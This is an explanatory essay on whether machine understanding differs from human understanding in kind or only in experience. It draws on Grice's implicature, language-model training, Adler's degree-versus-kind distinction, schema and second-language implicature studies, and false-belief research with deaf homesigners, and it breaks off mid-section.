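# Whether human and machine understanding differ in kind or only in experience

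## The two claims and what would tell them apart

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. These models answer questions, summarise books and carry on conversations, but they sometimes miss what a speaker left unsaid. People do too, most often when they lack the relevant experience. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these are the same sort of failure. Some hold that human and machine understanding differ only because people and machines have had different experiences, while others hold that some difference would remain however much experience a machine had.

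Much of the disagreement concerns tacit meaning, which is what an utterance or request assumes or conveys without stating. *Implicature*, an Indiana University teaching page for linguistics students, gives an example that shows how much of this meaning a hearer has to supply. One person asks, "Has John arrived?" and the other replies, "There is a blue car in the driveway." The questioner will normally conclude that John has come, although the reply mentions neither John nor arriving.

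### From the car to John

The standard account of how hearers do this comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) introduced the word "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without saying it and expects the hearer to infer. Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose, and proposed a cooperative principle, that speakers contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and perhaps no more (Quantity), say what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice hoped to show that anyone who wants to give and receive information has reason to follow these maxims. A hearer can therefore presume that a speaker is following them.

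With A for the questioner and B for the person who replies, the derivation runs as follows.

1. B has said that there is a blue car in the driveway. Taken literally, that is neither a yes nor a no.
2. A has no reason to think that B has stopped cooperating, so B presumably means the remark to bear on the question.
3. It bears on the question only if B thinks that the car is, or may be, John's. This is the step that needs knowledge of John's car, and nothing in the words supplies it.
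4. B knows that A can see this, and has done nothing to stop A from thinking it.
5. So B means A to conclude that John has arrived.

The maxim of Quality helps to explain why B did not simply say yes. Someone who has seen the car but not John has good evidence about the car and weaker evidence about John, and B's reply conveys no more than that evidence. Grice's closest example includes the same hedge. When a motorist has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the passer-by implicates that the garage is open, or at least may be.

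The inference depends mostly on the third step, and Grice's maxims give little help with it. In the encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature*, Allott makes the general criticism that the maxims can show that a speaker has implied something but still leave open what it was. Suppose that John drives a red car and his sister a blue one. The words and the maxims are the same as before, but now A will conclude that the sister has come. Grice did list background knowledge among the things a hearer relies on, along with the meaning of the words, the maxims and the context. He added that both parties must have all of this available and know or assume that they do. B's reply would therefore be odd if B had no idea that A knows John's car.

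A hearer who has never seen the car can often still work out what the reply means. In one of Allott's examples, Benjamin offers Amelia a glass of Chilean red and she answers that she does not drink cheap wine. Her answer is a refusal only if she thinks the wine is cheap, and a hearer who had no view of its price will infer from her answer that she does. In the same way, A can reason that the reply would be relevant if John had a blue car, so presumably he has one. But a hearer can't make this inference without other background knowledge, for instance that visitors come by car and park near the door.

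All of this is pragmatic inference, working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and assumptions about the speaker. Allott describes it as inference to the best explanation and contrasts it with deduction. The conclusion can be false even when every premise is true, and B can withdraw it without contradiction by adding that the car belongs to a neighbour.

### The two claims

Suppose a machine reads the exchange and replies that nobody has answered the question. According to the experience claim, the machine is like a stranger to the household. Human and machine understanding differ only because humans and machines have been exposed to different things, and the right exposure would remove the failure. According to the kind claim, some difference would remain however much experience the machine had, whether or not it showed up in this exchange.

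The two claims contradict each other, but their burdens of proof differ. Under the experience claim, every difference between human and machine understanding comes from experience, so a single difference that no amount of experience would remove refutes it. A defender of the kind claim needs only one such difference, but has to show that it would persist, and no finite trial shows what would happen with unlimited experience. How plausible either claim is also depends on what counts as experience, and the way developers make these machines matters to that question.

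### What a language model has been through

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how a language model is trained in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should give "deserved" and "expected" high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons, so that this word would have had a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces the average of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the next word and the others are the words before it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175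 billion weights, and training a network that large requires a correspondingly large amount of text, such as web pages, books and video transcripts.

Later stages, known as post-training, shape how the model answers and acts. Developers train it on conversations and teach it to follow instructions. Human workers compare several of its answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers use these preferences to adjust the weights again.

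Nobody has to explain to the network what a driveway is, and whether it learns anything about driveways is part of the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that accurate prediction forces a network to learn "a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. The driveway exchange supports his argument somewhat. If the next line of the story is "Then I'll put the kettle on", a network that treats the car as a sign of a guest is more likely to predict it than one that does not.

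### Three senses of "experience"

In one sense, experience is exposure to information by any route. In *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler described a child who hears the word "kindergarten", asks what it means, and learns that it is a place where children play together and learn. The child can then use the word before ever going to one. Adler thought this kind of learning sets people apart from chimpanzees. It is also the only kind open to a model trained purely on text, and such a model has been trained on far more text than any person could read.

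Experience can also mean sensing and acting, such as seeing the car, going outside to look in its window and finding that one was wrong. A text-only model has done none of this, though some newer systems take in images, use tools or control robots. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, defenders of machine intelligence argue that people would credit a bodiless alien with intelligence if it spoke to them by radio. Others reply that bodies matter because they bring feedback from an environment, to which an intelligent system has to adapt. The alien example shows that people can recognise intelligence without seeing a body, but it doesn't settle whether the alien could have become intelligent without such feedback. A related puzzle is grounding, or what connects words or inner symbols to the things they are about.

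Felt experience, meaning what it is like to see blue or to be tickled, is a separate matter. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, use the example of a tickle to present the case against machine understanding. A model can use the word "tickle" but has never had the sensation, and on this view understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, defends machine understanding without claiming that models feel anything. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that where they do, the kind they depend on is information being available across a system, which a model can have.

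An experience claim is much harder to test if it includes felt experience than if it is about exposure. Developers can add text, cameras and limbs to a system and compare what it does before and after. They have no comparable way to add feeling, and there is no agreed sign that they had succeeded.

### Three senses of "kind"

The claim that human and machine understanding differ in kind can also mean several things. It can mean that machines have a limit that no amount of data would remove, so there are questions they could never answer or tasks they could never do. This is the boldest version and the easiest to refute, since a machine would only have to do what it supposedly can't.

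A difference in kind can also mean that machines work by a different mechanism, which may give the same results. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who considers how the programs work will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time, which the table leaves implicit at best. The test scores cannot settle this disagreement, but testing both programs on a time missing from the table might, because the difference in mechanism then affects what they can do.

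The difference may instead be one of status, such as being answerable for what one says. Allott points out that a woman who turns down cake by saying she is on a diet has lied if she is not on one. If she is on one but means to eat the cake anyway, she has tried to mislead but has not lied. Likewise, B lies if there is no blue car, and misleads if there is one but B knows it belongs to a neighbour. A can reproach B in either case. If a model produces B's sentence, its accuracy does not settle whether there is anyone to reproach.

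Arguments in this field often shift from one sense of "understanding" to another. One example is the argument that a model has never felt a tickle, so it does not know what tickling is, so it will misjudge when people laugh. The premise is about feeling, but the conclusion is about performance. The argument works only if such judgements require the feeling, and a doctor who has never broken a leg can still tell a patient what to expect. The opposite argument also has a gap, because a model that now gives the answers people give does not necessarily reach them as people do, as LOOK-UP and EQUATION show.

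Whether a statement is a kind claim can depend on what "experience" means. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote in 2022, in a well-known sentence quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". If "experience" means exposure to text, that is a kind claim. If it includes sensing and acting, a supporter of the experience claim can agree and suggest giving the system other inputs, such as a camera.

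### Degree, threshold and radical difference

Adler offered more precise terms in the 1967 book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, which compares human beings with other animals and with machines. Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as with a longer and a shorter runway. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Adler divided differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. Ice, water and steam behave so differently that they seem to be three kinds of thing, but this difference in kind is superficial because it is caused by a difference of degree in the motion of their molecules.

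Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation paper on the book, restated the idea in symbols. In simplified form, x and y differ superficially in kind when x has Q and y lacks it because some graded property P is above a critical threshold in x and below it in y. They differ radically in kind when no such threshold explains the difference. Economos also noted Adler's category of merely apparent differences in kind, where the gap is large and intermediate cases are possible but missing.

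The threshold idea is a good reply to people who think strange machine errors count against the experience claim. If P is the amount of experience, a machine just below the threshold could seem to be a different sort of thing from a person, and more experience would carry it over. But a superficial difference in Adler's sense need not be a difference in experience, because P could be something else, such as the size and complexity of a brain. Adler reported that trained chimpanzees acquire several hundred symbols but have never learned one from a verbal description. If brain complexity explains this, Adler would have to call the difference superficial, even though no amount of further training would remove it. The kind claim can therefore be true without any radical difference.

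Radical differences are hard to find. Adler admitted that he had no safe example outside the human case, because someone could probably find an underlying difference of degree in any other. Economos argued that a difference in kind may also matter less than it sounds, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Some apparently radical differences may also depend on how we describe things. A single molecule has no temperature, but only because physicists define temperature for collections of molecules.

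In a lecture of August 1967, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (reprinted in 2007), Adler used Alan Turing's test to judge how human beings differ from the rest of nature. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If a machine passed, Adler said, human beings would differ from the rest of nature only superficially in kind. If machines kept failing, a radical difference would become more probable but never certain. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a note on a forthcoming book chapter, reports that language models have passed the test "by many measures". By Adler's rule that should settle the matter, yet according to the chapter something profound is still missing. Adler's rule is weak because it treats good conversation as proof of conceptual thought, which a person who judges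 LOOK-UP by its table would not accept.

### The dispute since 2022

Researchers were almost evenly divided when Mitchell and Krakauer wrote. They cite a 2022 poll of researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 people who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Disagreeing meant that no amount of data or computing power would be enough, but the question covered only models trained on text. A researcher who voted no might still have expected a robot to do better.

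One side was impressed by what larger networks trained on more text had achieved, including scores on some tests of language understanding that equalled or beat human ones. The other side held that the networks had learned the form of language without its meaning, and that observers were too quick to see a mind behind fluent text. Mitchell and Krakauer located human understanding in concepts, the compact mental models of causes that people build from little data and use to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. They asked whether talk of machine understanding is a category error, whether larger models come to build such concepts, and whether enormous systems of correlations might do the same job without them. They leaned towards the last possibility, which is a difference in kind in the mechanism sense, and suggested that machines may have new modes of understanding that suit some problems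 better than others.

By June 2026 machines had achieved more successes, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Mitchell still held that whatever internal models these systems have "are not like ours". The evidence is their "jagged intelligence", meaning that they do excellent work on one problem and fail bafflingly on a similar one. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on school sums when irrelevant remarks were added, such as one about a few small kiwis in a sum about counting fruit. Newer models have replaced those, so the result is now weak evidence of what machines cannot do. It remains better evidence of how the models work, since a pupil who can do the sum would not usually be confused by the size of the fruit. In August 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026)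 introduced Mitchell's view as one of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms.

Mitchell's explanation for the difference supports the kind claim less clearly. The explanation is that people have bodies, intervene in the world out of curiosity, and care about what follows from their actions. Having a body and intervening in the world count as experience, in the sense of sensing and acting, and engineers could in principle provide both. Curiosity and caring are harder to count as experience, because they influence which experiences a learner seeks out and what it takes from them. A supporter of the experience claim has to show either that enough experience would produce them or that understanding doesn't require them.

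### Taking experience away and giving it back

One way to separate the claims is to vary the experience and see what difference remains. Researchers can study people who lack some background, and they can supply machines with it. If people without the background fail where machines fail, the failure alone is not evidence of a difference in kind. If a machine then receives the background and succeeds, that supports the experience claim for that ability. If it still fails where a newly informed person succeeds, that supports the kind claim, in the sense of a limit on what machines can understand. Questions of mechanism require looking inside the system or using test items far from anything it has met, and test scores cannot settle questions of status.

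Second-language learners are a ready-made group for the human half of the comparison. The Indiana University page describes Lawrence Bouton's studies of advanced learners of English who had lived in the United States for different lengths of time. Those who had lived there for 17 months averaged 18.06 on a questionnaire about implicatures, and those who had lived there for 33 months averaged 18.80, not a significant difference. Bouton concluded that most of the learning takes place in the first 17 months. But the two groups were different people, so the figures do not track anyone's progress.

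The machine half needs controls, because a system can succeed for the wrong reason. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which an early language model, BERT, had to pick the statement that fitted an argument, and came close to human scores. Other researchers found that words such as "not" predicted many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT's scores fell to roughly chance. The matching control in the driveway exchange is to change the colour of John's car. A system that reports John's arrival whether his car is blue or red was not using the car as evidence. Questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, need similar controls.

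A failed test can also mislead, because a better question may bring out an ability that the first one missed. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what someone does on a given test, from competence, what they are able to do under suitable conditions. Researchers who study babies and animals have long had to allow for both misleading successes and misleading failures. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* draws on their methods and sets out six principles for testing machines.

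Even if a machine fails a well-controlled test, a defender of the experience claim can still argue that it needs more experience. This argument is stronger if the gap between machines and humans has been shrinking as machines gain experience, and weaker if large additions of experience have not narrowed it.

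## What people miss when they lack the background

Psychologists were studying how background knowledge affects human understanding long before language models existed. They give people a text, vary what those people know about its subject, and compare how they interpret it. Much of this work uses the idea of a schema, the organised knowledge of a type of situation that people use to fill in what a text leaves out. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the idea to memory research in 1932. He asked readers to retell an unfamiliar Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* recounts that they rearranged events, added causes that seemed to be missing, and left out whatever did not fit.

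### How a schema fills the gaps

*Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse* (Anderson, Reynolds and colleagues, 1976) describes a schema as a structure with slots for the people, things and actions that a situation usually involves. A reader understands a text by finding a schema that fits it and filling the slots, using likely guesses where the text gives no information. In one experiment it reports, people read that a housewife "spoke to the manager about the increased meat prices", and many later recalled that she had complained. To infer this, they had to know that shoppers dislike paying more and that managers influence prices. When the conversation was about a baseball game, people recalled the sentence roughly as written.

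In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson wrote a passage that leaves almost every detail unspecified. It describes a procedure that starts with arranging things into groups, although one pile may be enough. The passage says that anyone without the facilities has to go somewhere else, that it is better to do too few things at once than too many, and that mistakes can be expensive.

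The procedure is washing clothes. A reader who knows this can take the groups to be whites and colours, the facilities to be a washing machine, the "somewhere else" to be a launderette and the expensive mistake to be a shrunken jumper. Without the topic, a reader can infer very little. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* points out that such a reader can still tell that the things are not fixed to a surface, because they can form groups, and are not spheres or needles, because they can form a pile.

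Bransford and Johnson played a recording of the passage to 52 people. According to InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a revision page for school students, 18 of them learned the topic beforehand, 17 learned it only afterwards and 17 never learned it. They all rated how well they had understood the passage, from 1 to 7, and then wrote down what they could remember. Two judges checked each answer against a list of 18 ideas. The people who knew the topic beforehand gave higher ratings and remembered more. Learning it afterwards did not bring recall up to the same level, as *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* notes, so knowing the topic affected what people took in as they listened, not just how well they could recall it when they wrote.

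Researchers in California and Lancashire repeated the experiment in 2010 with 132 undergraduates, who read either the washing passage or another obscure one that a cartoon explained. Students who had the title or the full cartoon recalled 59% of the ideas, and the others recalled 42%. In three further experiments with different students, the gap was between 10 and 16 percentage points. These differences are reliable but moderate, and they probably understate what the uninformed students missed, because a student can remember that one pile may be enough without knowing what is in the pile.

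Presumably everyone in these experiments already knew about laundry, but some of them had no reason to think of it. *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* concludes that knowledge has no effect on learning until something activates it, and adds that children are particularly prone to leave what they know unused.

Adults also do this with their own traditions. In *Between the lines*, Peng, Logie and Della Sala (2026) had 75 native Chinese speakers read a story about a dinner party during the Mid-Autumn Festival. The story never named the festival or its customs. It described mooncakes, for instance, as golden, round pastries. Only 32% of readers recognised the festival. Another 34% saw nothing Chinese in the story and took the occasion for an ordinary dinner party or a Western holiday such as Christmas. Readers who identified more of the customs remembered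 more of the story, including details unrelated to the festival. But the researchers asked about the festival three days after the reading and did not control who recognised it, so more attentive readers may have both identified more customs and remembered more of the story.

### Readers who do not notice

People who hear the washing passage without its title tend to know that they have not understood it, and they rate their comprehension low. A text is more likely to mislead when it fits a schema the reader already has, because the reader reaches a sensible interpretation and has no reason to look for another.

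Anderson and colleagues wrote two passages that can each be read in two ways. In one, a man called Rocky gets up from a mat and plans to escape the strong lock holding him. Most people think he is a prisoner, but he could equally be a wrestler. In the other, four friends meet on a Saturday night, disagree about what to play, and later listen to "the score". Most people take this to be a card game, but it could be a rehearsal by a woodwind group.

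The readers were 30 students training to teach music and 30 students from weight-lifting classes, who were likely to know about wrestling. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions on each passage, and every question had one correct answer for each interpretation. On one passage, the weight-lifters chose the answer that fit wrestling 64% of the time and the music students 28%. On the other, the music students chose the answer that fit music 71% of the time and the weight-lifters 29%.

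This reversal is good evidence that knowledge made the difference. If one group had been better at reading, it should have done better on both passages. The two groups also remembered about the same amount overall. However, all the music students were women and all the weight-lifters were men, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of training and sex. A later replication by Sjogren and Timpson found that both training and sex were related to how people read the passages. Anderson and colleagues partly addressed the problem in a second study, in which 60 psychology students answered questions about their backgrounds. Their answers predicted how they read the card-game passage, with a multiple correlation of 0.53.

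Few readers noticed both interpretations. Averaged over the two passages, 62% said a second one had never occurred to them. Another 20% thought of it only during the test or the questionnaire that followed, and fewer than 20% thought of it while reading. Replications have generally confirmed the link with background but found more readers who were aware of both meanings, so the share who miss the second meaning probably depends on the circumstances.

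Other people may not notice either. Nearly a third of the accounts the students wrote from memory didn't clearly show which interpretation they had adopted. A teacher could give such an account full credit without learning whether the student had been thinking about a prison or a wrestling match.

### Two weddings and a lunch queue

When people read an unfamiliar story less well than a familiar one, the unfamiliar story may simply be harder. To address this, Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson (1978), in *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension*, gave Indian and American readers the same two texts, one about a typical Indian wedding and the other about a typical American one. According to the summary in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues, 1981), each group read about its own kind of wedding faster and remembered more of it. The details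 readers added to their own culture's wedding tended to be appropriate, but their memories of the foreign wedding contained more distortions that came from their own customs. As with the wrestlers and musicians, which group did better depended on the text, so neither text was simply harder.

Reynolds and colleagues looked for similar effects within one country. They studied "sounding", or "playing the dozens", a game of ritual insults found mainly among Black American boys. Players take turns insulting each other's families, typically their mothers, in front of an audience that judges who has done best. The researchers wrote a letter in which a boy describes an ordinary school day, including one such exchange in the lunch queue. They expected Black pupils to recognise the exchange as a game and white pupils to mistake it for a fight.

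The first experiment, with 186 eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14) in Chicago and a small Illinois town, gave a weak result. In this version of the letter, one boy bumps into another and nearly knocks two others over. One of them answers with a racial insult about who belongs at the back of the line, and the writer replies with a joke about cockroaches in the other boy's home. Pupils rated statements about the scene from 1 (the letter said it in the same words) to 4 (the letter neither said nor implied it). Black pupils gave statements describing a fight an average of 2.3 and those describing a game 3.2, while white pupils gave them 2.1 and 3.4. Both groups leaned towards a fight, and the difference between them was small in the ratings but clearer in their written summaries.

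The researchers then interviewed 31 pupils in St. Louis and found that the bump and the racial term had suggested real violence. They removed both, along with words that named the game, and wrote new insults about how ugly each boy had been at birth. They gave this version to 105 pupils, Black pupils in Memphis and white pupils in rural Illinois, and dropped nine who had not taken the task seriously. This time, Black pupils rated the game statements closer to the letter than the fight statements (2.2 against 3.0), while white pupils rated the fight statements closer (2.2 against 2.8).

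The pupils' own accounts, which were summaries in the first experiment and attempts at full recall in the second, showed these interpretations:

| | Fight | Verbal play | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Black pupils | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| First experiment, white pupils | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| Second experiment, Black pupils | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Second experiment, white pupils | 22% | 10% | 68% |

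So many accounts in the second experiment may have been unclear because the instructions asked pupils to use the letter's own words if they could, and copied words reveal little about what a pupil took them to mean. In the first experiment, too, repeating the letter's information was not a reliable sign of understanding it. White pupils' summaries contained more of that information than Black pupils' did, although white pupils more often took the game for a fight. One white boy remembered the name of the game but used it as a number, writing that fists "were flying by the dozens".

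When the researchers told one Black boy that white children had read the letter as a fight, he asked, "What's the matter? Can't they read?" But the weak first result limits what the study shows. When the letter included a shove and a slur, many Black pupils saw a fight too, so background did not override the text. The larger effect appeared only after the researchers had revised the letter to bring it out. The second experiment also compared a city school with country schools, but city life is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because white pupils from Chicago and from the country had given similar ratings in the first experiment.

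### Hints in a second language

Conversation likewise depends on background, including knowledge of what people in a community expect of one another. *Factors Influencing the Comprehension of Conversational Implicatures by Native and Non-Native Speakers* (Kavetska, 2021) describes an exception to Grice's maxim of Quantity that Keenan reported from Madagascar in 1976. A Malagasy speaker who knows where their mother is may still answer that she is either at home or at the market. A Western listener will conclude that the speaker doesn't know which, but a Malagasy listener will not, because people there don't expect fuller answers.

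This finding led Bouton to design a test for learners of English. Bouton asked American and foreign students to explain in their own words what the speakers in short scenes meant, then used the Americans' most common interpretation as the correct answer and the foreign students' most common ones as the wrong options. In one scene, David has a spare theatre ticket because his date has cancelled, and Mark, whose sister is coming for the weekend, asks whether David has ever met her. The correct answer is that Mark is suggesting David take her. In 1988 Bouton gave 33 items to 436 international students entering an American university. They chose the expected answer 62.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a group of 28 Americans.

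The method probably made this gap larger, since it offered foreign students mistakes that other foreign students had made. The score also measures agreement with most Americans, who did not always agree among themselves. Some of the students may also have had trouble with the English, as their scores on TOEFL, a standard test of English, ranged widely, from 467 to 672 (Kudo, 2021, *A study comparing Brazilian and Japanese high school students' understanding*).

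Kavetska's partial replication, which used 17 items, found a smaller gap: 139 non-native speakers scored 76% and 22 native speakers scored 84%. The non-native speakers mostly rated their own English as advanced, and scores rose with those ratings, from 73% at the lowest level to 80% at the highest. Language therefore accounts for some of the difference, but knowing the language well does not guarantee the expected answer. A group of 26 German speakers who took the test in German averaged 78%, while another group of Germans who took it in English averaged 86%.

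Two of Kavetska's items show the effect of specific knowledge more directly. In one, a teacher is asked about a student's term paper and replies that it was well typed. In the other, a reference letter for a philosophy post praises the candidate's English and attendance. Both remarks imply a poor opinion, but only to someone who knows what academics normally praise. Of the 17 respondents who had studied philosophy, 65% recognised the criticism in one item and 94% in the other, compared with 31% and 67% of everyone else. The two groups did about equally well on the rest of the test, so the philosophy group was not simply better at taking hints. Fewer than half of the native speakers thought the teacher disliked the paper.

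Kudo concluded that cultural background made no significant difference. The study gave ten adapted items to 63 high-school students in São Paulo and 63 in Sapporo, all of whom had studied English for five years. Excluding one item whose Brazilian answers add up to 75, the Brazilians chose the expected answer about 44% of the time and the Japanese about 46%. But the study had no group of native speakers, and the scores may be this low because both groups lacked much the same knowledge of English-speaking life.

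The one item with a large difference was about the weather. A student in Sydney asks whether it is very cold outside, and her flatmate answers, "It's December." Only 10 Brazilians took this to mean it was warm, while 36 thought it was very cold. In the Japanese version, set in Sapporo in July, 33 students chose the expected answer. Kudo points out that São Paulo has cool days in December, so students there have less reason to infer the weather from the month. Local experience seems to have affected what people understood on this item, though the study found little effect of culture overall.

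Learners do improve, though slowly. Four and a half years after the first test, Bouton retested 30 of the original students. According to Kudo, they had progressed considerably but still differed from native speakers on some items. Bouton (1994), in *Conversational implicature in a second language*, took this as a reason to teach implicature in class. There is some evidence that this works. In an Argentine language school, Cignetti and Di Giuseppe divided 26 learners into two groups and taught implicature to only one. That group improved significantly, and the group on the ordinary course did less well on the second test. Bouton particularly recommended teaching formulaic cases, such as answering a question with "Is the Pope Catholic?" to mean "obviously yes". Learners can recognise this pattern after one explanation, whereas understanding a remark about a well-typed essay depends on knowing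 the particular setting.

### How much it takes to repair the failure

These studies support the experience claim for people. Adults with no impairment misunderstand texts and remarks because they lack relevant knowledge or don't think to use it, and they often don't notice. The best evidence comes from the studies in which each group did better on a different text. The second-language studies are weaker evidence because knowledge of the culture is hard to separate from knowledge of the language.

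But the missing background is usually quick to supply. Listeners can make sense of Bransford and Johnson's whole passage if they are told beforehand that it is about washing clothes, because they already know about laundry and only need to be told that it is relevant. Someone who has never heard of ritual insults needs a longer explanation. Reynolds and colleagues explain the game in a paragraph, and it is reasonable to expect that most people could then read the letter as an account of play, though the researchers did not test this by explaining the game to white pupils and asking them to read the letter again.

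A hint can be too weak. Most of Anderson and colleagues' readers said a second interpretation had never occurred to them, although they had just answered multiple-choice questions that included it. An explanation can also fail when it competes with a schema that people have relied on for years. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of gifted physics pupils who used Newton's terms correctly but still believed, as Aristotle had, that an object needs a constant force to keep moving at a constant speed. They had heard the correct account, probably more than once. In most of the other cases, people lacked only a single fact or the name of a familiar activity, which another person could have given them in a sentence.

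## Whether people need experience to read other minds

A hearer needs more than facts about cars or festivals to work out what a speaker means. When B mentions the blue car, A also has to consider what B has seen and what B thinks A knows. This draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Someone without this ability could not work out what the speaker meant even after being told any missing facts. Researchers have therefore asked whether the ability itself depends on experience, and some of their best evidence comes from people who grew up without a language.

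### The false-belief task

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that chimpanzees could predict how a person would solve a problem. Daniel Dennett and others objected that a chimpanzee could succeed just by considering how it would solve the problem itself (Begby 2023, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*). A better test would involve a person who is mistaken, because the test subject's own view of the situation would then give the wrong prediction.

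In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. They told the children a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out, then asked where Maxi would look for it. None of the children aged three to four reliably chose the first cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. A version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, became the standard test. In a 1985 study, 85% of typically developing children with an average age of about four and a half passed it. So did 86% of an older group with Down's syndrome, but only 20% of autistic children, whose average age was nearly twelve. Many psychologists concluded that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, is partly separate from general intelligence.

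These tests require a child to follow a story and understand a question. A person with little language might fail for that reason alone, so researchers who want to know what language contributes to reading other minds need a test that hardly uses it.

### Four adults without a conventional language

In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, who had never learned a spoken or signed language. Their families could hear and did not sign, and none of the four had more than a year and a half of schooling. Each had invented a system of gestures, known as homesign, to communicate with relatives and neighbours. They had fairly ordinary social lives and showed no sign of social impairment.

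One comparison group was six deaf adults from the first generation to use Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created among themselves at a school in Managua from the late 1970s. These adults had joined the signing community between the ages of two and five and had 6 to 13 years of schooling. The other group was eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but mostly had little or no schooling.

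All three groups could work out what another person sees. When the experimenter held up two pictures back to back, such as a cat and a cap, everyone could say which one the experimenter was looking at. They also picked out photographs showing how a mug or a toy truck looked from the experimenter's side. The groups did about equally well on this harder task, though one homesigner and one Spanish speaker mostly chose their own view. In another task, the experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, laid the developing print face down and replaced the duck with a truck. Everyone who took part knew that the print would show the duck.

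The false-belief tasks began by giving each participant a false belief. In one, the experimenter set out plates of one, two and four cookies and asked which plate was best. Everyone chose the plate of four, tried a cookie from it and discovered that those cookies were ceramic. When asked again, everyone chose the plate of two. Then a member of the research team who had seen none of this came in, and the participant had to predict which plate they would choose. The right answer was the plate of four.

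In the other task, participants matched a pen to paper, a jug of water to a glass, and a matchbox to a candle or cigarettes. The matchbox turned out to contain a key, which belonged with a padlock or a lockbox. Participants then had to predict what a newcomer would match the matchbox to, and the correct answer was the candle or cigarettes. They learned how to mark a prediction on a picture sheet in practice rounds with stickers, and they received a small payment for each correct prediction.

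The numbers who passed were as follows.

| | Homesigners | Nicaraguan signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed made the same mistake of predicting that the newcomer would act on the truth, by choosing the two real cookies or matching the matchbox to the lock. Poor memory cannot explain this, because someone who had forgotten the trick would have judged by appearances and answered correctly. The participants also understood predictions in general, since they all predicted correctly once the newcomer had discovered the trick too.

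But the study included only four homesigners. If the seven people who passed the cookie task had been picked at random from all 18, there would have been about an 11% chance that none was a homesigner. For the matchbox task, which only four people passed, the chance is about 33%. A larger follow-up, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018), tested 35 deaf Peruvians aged 6 to 22 with up to 16 years of language experience. All but one passed the photograph task, but only seven passed the cookie task and eleven the matchbox task. Older participants with more language experience were more likely to pass the cookie task, but language experience did not predict success on the matchbox task.

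### Talking about what people think

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, provide further evidence that language matters. They tested the same users of Nicaraguan Sign Language twice, two years apart, as their language changed. Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency* describes the picture story, in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. Participants chose between a picture of the returning boy looking in the old place and one of him looking in the new place. They also described short videos, which let the researchers check whether they used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

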